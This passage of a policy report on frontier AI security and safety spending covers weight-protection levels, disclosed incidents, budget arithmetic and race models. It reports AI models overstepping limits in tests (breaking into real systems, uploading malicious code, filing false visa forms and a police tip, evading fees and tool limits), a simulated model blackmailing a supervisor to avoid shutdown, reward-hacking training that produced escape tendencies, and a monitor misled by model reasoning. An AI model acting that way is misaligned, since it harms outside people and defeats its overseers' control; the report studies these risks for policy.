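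Companies also hire testers to attack these defences. RAND expects outside reviews from level 2. At level 3 it calls for an elite team with substantial funding, access to the company's designs and code, and permission to act as an insider. At level 4 the testers need experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. These tests are some of the best evidence a regulator could ask for, because they show how well the defences work rather than how much they cost.

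Imitation requires different measures, since the imitator may look like an ordinary customer. Anthropic shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. On Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens the notes that the main model writes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on the altered transcripts, which were clearly less useful for improving coding and hacking ability. The results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get round them. The measures also mean that customers see less of how the model reached its answer.

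### How long level 5 would take, and what it would cost

In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve level 5. Two years later, the main result is a plan from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that brings together security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre companies. It wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, concentrates on work that takes years, such as building shielded facilities and persuading chip makers to change their designs.

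Its timetable is tight. In the draft, a primary use for level 5 is protecting a developer that is close to fully automating AI research, and the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. If both forecasts are right, the models that most need this protection could arrive before it or at about the same time.

The clearest public cost estimate is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study. Nevo proposes that the US government start with small pilot facilities that would run models but not train them, then build full-scale secure data centres with private partners. These data centres would need "tens of billions" of dollars. For comparison, Anthropic was spending about $22 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026.

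That figure covers entire data centres, however, and large AI data centres are very expensive even without extra security. The added cost of securing one could be much smaller, but Nevo doesn't estimate it separately. A spending floor would have to separate security costs from the data centre's other costs. If a company could count all of a $20 billion secure data centre as security spending, it could meet almost any quota while mostly buying chips it wanted for other reasons.

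Much of the burden of high security also doesn't appear in a developer's security spending. Researchers may have to work in guarded rooms, leave their phones outside, wait for a colleague's approval and stop sharing files with other offices. These rules could take up weeks of research time. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures for levels 4 and 5 that would harm productivity and collaboration.

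A developer also can't buy everything it needs. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank possible improvements. The leaders rated a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important. They also wanted governments to share secret intelligence about threats and to help pay for security that companies can't justify commercially. These conclusions are reasonable, but several of the writers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand its market. Nevo is also a senior author of this study and an author of both RAND studies, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it might seem.

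### What developers have achieved

Promises to protect model weights are now common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers and finds measures for securing weights in all but one, that of the South Korean company Naver. The promises vary in strength. Nevo criticises Google DeepMind for planning only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The criticism of DeepMind concerns version 2.0 of its framework, which DeepMind has since replaced.

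Anthropic has published more about its actual defences. Its August 2026 risk report lists ten controls on access to its weights, including caps on outgoing data, approval by two people, physical security keys and hourly identity checks for the most privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic also divides its network into separate parts, monitors it centrally for unusual activity and allows only approved programs to run. It redacted caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version, without revealing which six. That may be sensible, since the caveats could help attackers, but it means outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

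These controls belong to Anthropic's "ASL-3" standard, the third level on the company's own safety scale. Anthropic says the standard protects weights against non-state attackers. The August report lists criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies as the attackers the standard covers. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or governments that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop such attackers.

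ASL-3 therefore differs from RAND's level 3, despite the matching number. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, including a senior member of the research team. Anthropic's policy has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. That definition includes many of the people a spy would most want to bribe. Anthropic's controls, especially approval by two people, would still make it harder for such an employee to steal the weights, but the company doesn't claim they would prevent it.

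This matters more as the models improve. The August report revealed that Anthropic has an unreleased model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company for its openness but thinks protection that doesn't cover attacks by states is inadequate for a model whose theft he says would be "extremely bad". His view is hard to dispute, given how much a leading state could spend on trying to steal it.

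Some developers may also lack basic protections. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, one of the people behind the level 5 standard says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' laptops. RAND expects companies at level 2 and above to keep weights only on servers, so any developer that still allows weights on laptops does not meet level 2.

It is harder to find out what developers spend on any of this. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, describes independent security assessments, threat modelling and contractual requirements for vendors, but its security section gives no budget or staff count. A regulator setting a minimum for spending on external security would therefore lack even a rough starting point like the 6 percent estimate for safety research.

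### Known cases

In the clearest recent case of unauthorised use, contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform in April 2026 and obtained an API key. They worked for data-labelling vendors, which supply human judgments for training. The key gave them access to Anthropic models including Mythos Preview, which the company had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that the contractors had not reached the model weights or customer data.

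The response was fast once it started, but two weeks is a long time to have access to a restricted model. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors probably didn't use the model for biological weapons. He would worry most about distillation, in which they could have used the model's outputs to train another model to imitate it.

A separate failure shows how many outsiders can have some form of access to a model. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not apply the classifiers that block help with biological weapons to traffic from its human feedback vendors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, published by The Next Web, treats this as the most serious disclosure in the August report. This was a guardrail failure, not a theft, but it involved about 50,000 people whom only the vendors had vetted.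 The same setting also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Even if a developer vets its own employees carefully, that does little about the risk from so many people employed by other companies.

Anthropic has also seen attackers use stolen accounts or API keys against the customers who owned them, and caught several only by comparing many requests over time. Others are imitating Anthropic's models through distillation, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the August report.

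None of these cases involved copied weights. This is only mildly reassuring, because the best attackers often go unnoticed for years, and several of RAND's experts said most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND does cite leaks of weights from Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024, and considers at least one of those models to have been among the best then available.

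### Why the cost rises as models improve

Anthropic gives three reasons to expect weight security to become harder. First, the company keeps adding compute from different providers, some with weaker security than others. Second, AI may improve attackers' abilities faster than companies can improve their defences. Third, as developers make it more difficult to imitate models through distillation or use them without authorisation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. Success against distillation can therefore increase the need to spend on protecting the weights.

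AI progress could also weaken developers' existing defences. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without the right key. If an AI system found a much faster way to solve one of them, developers would have to find and replace all the encryption that depended on it just to restore the protection they had before.

Extra layers of security wouldn't necessarily avoid this expense. The draft level 5 standard, for example, calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between buildings, so that a fault in one product doesn't expose the data. If both devices depend on the same weak algorithm, the developer has to upgrade or replace both.

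## How do outside security and internal safety depend on each other?

Someone who steals a model's weights escapes most of the guardrails that the developer paid for. Misuse classifiers are separate models, monitoring runs on the developer's servers, and a ban on an abusive customer works only while the developer controls the account. Refusals are trained into the weights, so the thief copies those too, but can train the model further until it stops refusing. This takes far less compute than making the model did.

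Three incidents at Anthropic give a rough idea of how much the separate guardrails matter. In July 2026 the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had run them with their safety training intact but without its usual classifiers and monitoring. A stolen copy would be in much the same state until the thief altered it, because the thief would not get those guardrails with the model. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked all three incidents.

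### AI agents with an employee's access

Security depends on internal safety too, because developers now give AI agents some of the access they give employees. An agent that writes code needs a login, permission to change files and a way to start jobs on the company's chips. Like a bribed engineer, an agent that misuses this access doesn't have to break in, and it can do much of the same damage.

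By April 2026, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview heavily for coding, data generation and other agent work. The company didn't believe the model had dangerous goals of its own, but had seen that it was willing to take misaligned actions to complete its tasks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) lists both theft of the weights and the company's own models hacking their way out of its systems as security risks. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reduced the number of accounts, both human and software, with standing access to weights or customer data.

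An agent is a smaller risk than a bribed employee in some ways and a larger one in others. The developer can test an agent thousands of times before trusting it and record everything it does, which it couldn't do with an employee. But many copies of the same model work at once, so one bad tendency can appear across the company. Outsiders don't know how much damage that could do. In a follow-up congressional letter, US Rep. Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

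Much of the evidence about agents as insiders comes from simulations. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic studied simulated agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. These cases show what a model might do with an employee's access, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

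Security depends on alignment because careless training can create a threat inside the company. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments where it could score well by cheating. In simulations, the trained model was inclined to break out of its test environment and attack both internal and outside systems, and it behaved worse than it had before this training. The experiment can't show how likely this is in practice, because Anthropic chose the flawed environments on purpose and another AI model simulated the results of every action.

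The real incidents involved both kinds of failure. An outside partner built the hacking tests, mistakenly left them connected to the internet, and told the models they had no internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Anthropic at first treated these cases mainly as operational failures. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a critic's complaint that the company told Congress the cause was misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later backed away from that claim. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also misaligned. They tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and were willing to risk harm to finish a narrow task. The company still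 believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

Both explanations can be right. Better isolation would have kept the models off the internet, and better alignment would have kept them from attacking anyone once online. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, against about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even with that improvement, a developer would still need isolation.

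### The government websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further cases, some involving websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evading limits on the tool they used to fetch web pages. The company said the cases had minimal effect and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations.

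*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police separately said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model.

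The White House's AI task force called all this "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told AI companies they must report such incidents. "Unauthorised access" fits some of the cases better than others. Anyone can open a public visa form, so the wrong there was submitting false applications. Evading a fee or token requirement is closer to what most people mean by the term. InternetUA's *Втручання у держресурси США* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Anthropic's account, reports one such case, in which a model requested a key to a government site so that it could download statistics without paying.

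More spending on external security, as a spending floor would normally define it, would have done little here. Nobody attacked Anthropic or took its weights, so better locks and staff vetting would not have stopped the visa forms from going out. The relevant spending is on internal safety, including guardrails that limit what a model can reach during a test and alignment research that makes the model less likely to file a false police tip.

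Anthropic's immediate response was mostly guardrails. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations. InternetUA adds that it restricted the models' web tools and built new systems to detect and block such actions. Taking a test offline is probably cheap, but it doesn't solve the problem for customers, many of whom want agents that can use the web and so need models that behave well while connected.

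### Which measures address which threats

The table below matches common measures to four threats. "Partly" means the measure helps in some cases or as a second line of defence, and an asterisk marks measures that directly address more than one threat. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Measure | Outside hacker | Bribed insider | Malicious customer | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws, strong logins | Yes | No | No | Partly |
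| Few accounts with access to weights* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limits on outgoing traffic* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Approval by two people* | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staff vetting | No | Yes | No | No |
| Logging and monitoring of activity* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse classifiers and trained refusals | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Alignment research | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |

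Most of the measures marked with an asterisk are ones developers would normally buy as security. They work against several threats because they limit what an account can do, whoever or whatever is using it. For example, a cap on outgoing traffic slows the copying of model weights whether a hacker, an employee or an AI agent started it.

These measures do much less about malicious customers, who use the model through ordinary customer access. Anthropic (2026) describes cases of customers abusing Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and argues that AI helps attackers mainly by letting them work faster and more widely with fewer resources. To stop such customers, developers have to rely mostly on classifiers and refusals, with monitoring to catch what those miss. These safeguards can also help against a bribed insider who wants to use a model rather than steal it, but only if the developer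 applies them to its own staff and contractors. As the previous section described, Anthropic failed to apply its biological weapons classifiers to its feedback vendors for eleven months.

Alignment research partly protects against insiders, because a well-aligned agent might refuse to help an employee smuggle out the model's weights. It does not protect against outside hackers, who can retrain the model once they have a copy.

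### Dividing a budget

A developer shouldn't neglect either outside security or internal safety. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over some period there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster from stolen weights and a 10 percent chance of one from a failure of internal safety. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent.

The developer now has some extra money. It could spend it all on one risk and cut that risk to 1 percent, or divide it and cut each risk to 4 percent. The first option leaves a 10.9 percent chance of at least one disaster:

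1 − (0.99 × 0.90) = 0.109

The second leaves 7.8 percent:

1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.078

Spending everything on one side leaves the other risk at 10 percent, so the total can't fall below that. Dividing the money would be worse than concentrating it if each risk fell only to 7 percent, because the total would then be 13.5 percent. In this example, dividing the money is better if it gets both risks below about 5.6 percent.

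The two risks aren't really independent, though. A company that rushes a release may test both its servers and its model badly, so the failures will tend to happen together. If they always did, the chance of at least one disaster would be 10 percent instead of 19, but every disaster would involve both failures. A single weakness can also defeat two layers of protection. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the faulty reasoning behind the model's actions also misled the monitor.

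Spending on either security or safety can also lower the risk that the other addresses. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points of theft risk come from the developer's own AI agents, and that better alignment reduces this part in proportion to the internal risk. Cutting the internal risk from 10 percent to 1 percent would then also cut the theft risk from 10 percent to 6.4 percent. With the other assumptions unchanged, the totals are as follows.

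| Use of the extra money | Chance of at least one disaster, risks independent | Same chance, with part of the theft risk coming from agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 19% |
| All on security | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| All on internal safety | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Divided | 7.8% | 6.9% |

Splitting the money is still best, but spending it all on internal safety is now nearly as good, while spending it all on security is no better than before. This effect should grow as a developer hands more work to agents. Misuse guardrails could have a similar effect, because hackers might use an AI model to attack the company that made it. Anthropic now counts the use of misappropriated models, its own or others', to attack its systems as a security risk.

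The dependence of guardrails on security pulls the other way. Suppose that misuse of an unguarded model carries a 20 percent chance of disaster and that guardrails cut this to 2 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone steals the weights and so gets an unguarded copy, the overall chance is:

(0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 3.8%

Perfect guardrails would bring the risk down to 2 percent. Cutting the chance of theft to 1 percent, with the guardrails unchanged, would bring it down to about 2.2 percent and may well be easier. The better a developer's guardrails are, the more protection a theft destroys. If the guardrails did nothing, preventing theft would not reduce this particular risk.

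A fixed ratio between the two budgets would therefore suit some developers badly. A developer with strong guardrails but weights stored on poorly protected servers should spend its next dollar on security. One with well-protected weights but thousands of loosely supervised agents probably needs alignment research and monitoring more. Both could sensibly start with the measures marked with an asterisk, because a developer can buy those before it knows which threat is largest.

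### Letting outside evaluators in

Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer has missed or would rather not publicise. But using them means giving model access to people and computers that the developer doesn't control. That access can be unusually risky. For example, evaluators may need the classifiers that block hacking turned off to measure accurately how well a model can hack.

The 2026 incidents show that this risk is real. All four break-ins that Anthropic has found in its own tests, including one found after July, were in tests built by the same outside partner. Britain's AI Security Institute had a separate incident when it tested Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects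 on real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

Anthropic responded by pausing outside hacking tests of unreleased models, so for a time better containment meant less outside scrutiny. It has since resumed them under stricter conditions. Anthropic asks testers to isolate the model from the internet by default, check the isolation before each evaluation, state clearly what the model may do, and monitor it in real time so that they can stop a run. A small nonprofit may struggle to pay for these measures. A spending rule that let developers count the cost of secure test facilities for evaluators would ease the conflict.

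Secrecy is a separate obstacle, and confidential review can reduce it. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluation group METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of a risk report. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. For the break-ins, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and let employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. None of this requires handing over the weights. But the public still has to trust the reviewer, and the reviewer needs the company's permission to get access.

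### One minimum or two

A law could set one minimum for security and internal safety together, or a separate minimum for each. The risk with a joint minimum is that a company could meet much of it with ordinary cybersecurity, such as protecting payroll, customer records and office laptops, which every large business would do without a law about AI.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer with a budget of $10 billion already spends $600 million on cybersecurity and $200 million on internal safety. A joint minimum of 10 percent would require $1 billion in total, so the company would have to spend $200 million more, all of which could go to cybersecurity. Separate minimums of 5 percent would require $500 million for each, so the company would have to add $300 million to internal safety.

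Separate minimums would also let a regulator set the one for internal safety in compute and the one for security in money. With a joint minimum, the regulator would have to convert between the two.

The best argument for a joint minimum is that a company may know where it is weakest and needs to be able to respond. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Separate minimums would not have prevented these moves, because the staff came from product and capability work. But they could stop a company that spends only the minimum on internal safety from moving some of that money to deal with an urgent security flaw.

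A joint minimum for safety and security spending also avoids arguments about how to classify measures that serve both, such as limits on what an agent's account can do. With separate minimums, a company has a reason to count these measures toward whichever minimum it hasn't met.

Combining a joint minimum with separate minimums would keep most of the advantages of both. The law could require 10 percent in total, with at least 4 percent each for security and internal safety and the other 2 percent wherever the company thinks best. The example company would spend an extra $200 million, the same as under the joint minimum. But because it already spends more than 4 percent on security, all of that money would have to go to internal safety, which it had neglected.

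The company could still weaken the rule by relabelling its spending. If it reclassified $100 million of access controls from security to internal safety, it would need only $100 million of new internal safety work to meet that minimum, and could spend the other $100 million on security. Counting each dollar only once doesn't prevent this, so the law would also have to assign measures that serve both purposes to one category in advance. The law could exclude ordinary cybersecurity by counting only the protection of model weights and of the systems that train, test and run models.

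## Why might companies spend too little, and how much would be worth spending?

A spending minimum helps only if companies would otherwise spend too little. Developers already have reasons to pay for safety and security, but the amount that is best for a company may be well below what would be best for everyone else.

### Harm to outsiders, and the limit on what a company can lose

If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic, almost all the victims would be people who had never dealt with the developer. Economists call a cost that a company's decisions impose on others an externality, and the company has little financial reason to count it. Courts can shift the cost back to the company by making it pay damages, but only up to what the company owns.

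Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that its model causes $1 trillion of damage. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year would halve that chance, sparing the public an average of $5 billion of damage a year. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion. Even if a court were certain to hold it liable, the safeguard would save it an average of only $500 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard.

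Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds this problem and several others in the frontier AI industry, and proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance as a remedy. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.) Trout also points to overconfident founders. A founder who believes disaster is nearly impossible will underspend even if the company would have to pay for all the damage.

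Theft of model weights is a partial exception, because the weights are among a developer's most valuable property and it would guard them even if it cared nothing for the public. But it would stop once further protection cost more than the developer expected it to save, and the public could lose far more than the developer if a hostile state stole the weights.

### Research that rivals can use for free

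A company that pays for safety research often can't keep all the benefit. Suppose a new way of detecting deceptive models costs $300 million to develop and would be worth $100 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $500 million, so the research is worth doing, but none of them would pay for it alone. Trout discusses both this spillover of knowledge and the fixed, upfront costs of safety research. In this example, a company would have to spend the $300 million before anyone knew whether the method worked, and the amount would be the same whether one model or fifty used it.

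The developer could keep the method secret, but then the other four models would stay less safe. It also has a reason to share the method, because the companies have a common reputation. Trout compares their situation to that of the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, the American plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. A similar accident at one AI company could lead to public anger at all of them and regulation of the whole industry. Each company therefore benefits when its rivals are safer, but would still prefer that someone else paid for the safety work.

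Spillovers are a good reason to expect companies to spend too little on research into alignment and new guardrails. They are a much weaker reason to expect too little spending on external security, because a guarded building or a vetted employee protects only the company that pays for it.

### What customers will pay for

Developers also lose sales when their models are unsafe, and many guardrails are features of a good product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety this commercial pressure produces. In the paper, one developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the developer and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

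Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, since an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. But the developer may spend too little, because its training makes every agency's chatbot safer, while it has to bargain over fees and collects only part of the benefit. If $8 million of training would save the agencies $10 million, but the developer could recover only $6 million in higher fees, it wouldn't do the training.

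Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The reply that customers pay for safety also applies mainly to everyday errors. Customers want a model that follows instructions, gets its facts right and keeps their data private. They have much less reason to pay for a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, because most of them will notice it only when it blocks an innocent question. They also gain little directly from monitoring of the developer's own agents, defences against foreign spies, or research on how to align models that don't exist yet. Trout similarly argues that markets already push companies to prevent small accidents and accidents that harm their own customers, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm everyone else.

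Developers pay for some of this work anyway. Anthropic, for instance, runs biological weapons classifiers even though few customers would miss them. Worried staff, fear of regulation and the founders' beliefs probably all contribute. The economic argument therefore predicts that companies will spend something on these things, but too little.

### A model of a race

A developer may spend less on safety than it wants to, because a rival could get ahead while it does the extra work. The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016).

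In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

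μ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest possible team that keeps all its precautions by dropping all of its own. If μ is 10, dropping precautions makes little difference.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same safety level, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount ε. Two things change:

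- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety while the gain exceeds the loss. They stop when the two are equal:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

(If μ is at least *en*, the teams choose complete safety.) With five teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

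| Situation | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race usually becomes more dangerous when more teams compete. It is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more in deciding who wins. Knowing their own and their rivals' capabilities makes teams less careful, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

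The model also shows why a rule for everyone can work where a voluntary promise fails. In the five-team example, a team that raises its safety level from 0.2 to 0.3 on its own cuts its chance of winning from 20 percent to about 12 percent, so no team would do it alone. If a rule requires all five to do it, each still has a 20 percent chance of winning and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 70 percent, which leaves every team better off.

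This model assumes that every precaution slows development, but some real safety work, such as training an AI system to follow instructions, also improves the product. It also assumes that teams choose only once, without seeing what the others choose, whereas real developers watch each other. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants tended to match their opponent's previous choice between safe and unsafe development.

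*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. When the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value for them.

### When fear of disaster is enough

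Companies that can respond to each other may do better. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change their speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can move at top speed. There is no risk of disaster while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

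What happens depends on how large that risk is:

- If it is low, the firms race, because the profit from being ahead outweighs the danger.
- If it is in a middle range, they may race or hold back together. Each is willing to slow down only if it expects the other to respond in kind.
- If it is high, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never does.

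In one numerical example, the middle range of disaster rates is 0.5 to 1 per unit of time. Faster safety research lowers this range, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

Openness helps in this model, whereas it did harm in the older one. A firm that can hide a new AI model for a long time before release can build up a lead before its rival reacts, which makes restraint harder to maintain. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, which seems closer to the real industry. But safety progress in their model is free and happens at a fixed rate, so the model can't be used to estimate how much anyone should spend on safety. The firms also care only about their own profits, so they might accept a risk that is far too high for the public.

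*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the effect of competition between developers from the effect of each developer ignoring the danger it poses to others. In the main scenario, three developers decide whether to delay for another month. Together, they would accept the delay if it lowered the total danger by at least 0.25 percent. A developer deciding alone would require a reduction of at least 8.3 percent. Of that, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience for profit, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other two, and 7.5 from competition for customers.

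When Gan averages over the order of removing the two forces, the contest explains 65 percent of the extra risk from racing, or 44 percent in a less dangerous scenario. Without this fairer comparison, the contest looks overwhelmingly important, mostly because Gan set its strength to make the developers put half their compute into capability research. Neither comparison includes harm to the public, because the model counts only the developers' own losses.

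Gan also tests something close to a spending floor. In the model, if every developer raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. The drop would be larger if the developers didn't also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, which leaves no compute for customers. Real companies need revenue and couldn't do that, so they would probably offset less of a floor's benefit than the developers in the model do.

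### Jones's calculation

These models suggest that companies will spend too little, but not by how much. The best-known attempt to put a number on it is by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the figure of about $10 million per life that US agencies use when they write safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth:

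1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $86,000. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3 percent. His estimate counts only people who are alive now.

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones expresses this as:

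*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income to spend, δ is the risk, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million gives a *V* of about 180, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With values Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8 percent.

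His full model replaces the fixed η with a curve along which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, cutting the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The model's best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade.

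Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount was 1 percent of GDP or more, over $310 billion a year.

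### A problem with the units

The baseline result is inconsistent with Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $136,000 per person, but removing the entire risk would be worth only $100,000. In the model, that spending removes only a third of the risk, a reduction worth about $33,000.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 paper. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in multiples of one year's consumption, so the cost gets only a tenth of its proper weight. His August 2025 slides and the 2026 interview repeat the resulting averages. The table compares his results with the same model's results when both quantities use the year as their unit.

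| Assumptions | Jones's result, share of GDP a year | With matching units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |
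| 5% risk | Not given | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | Not given | 15.8% |

Even as published, Jones's results are quite sensitive to how effective spending is. His figure rises from 7.2 to 15.8 percent when the share of avoidable risk removed by spending a year's GDP goes from a fifth to a half, because more effective spending is more worth doing. It falls to 12.5 percent when that share reaches four-fifths, because less spending is then enough.

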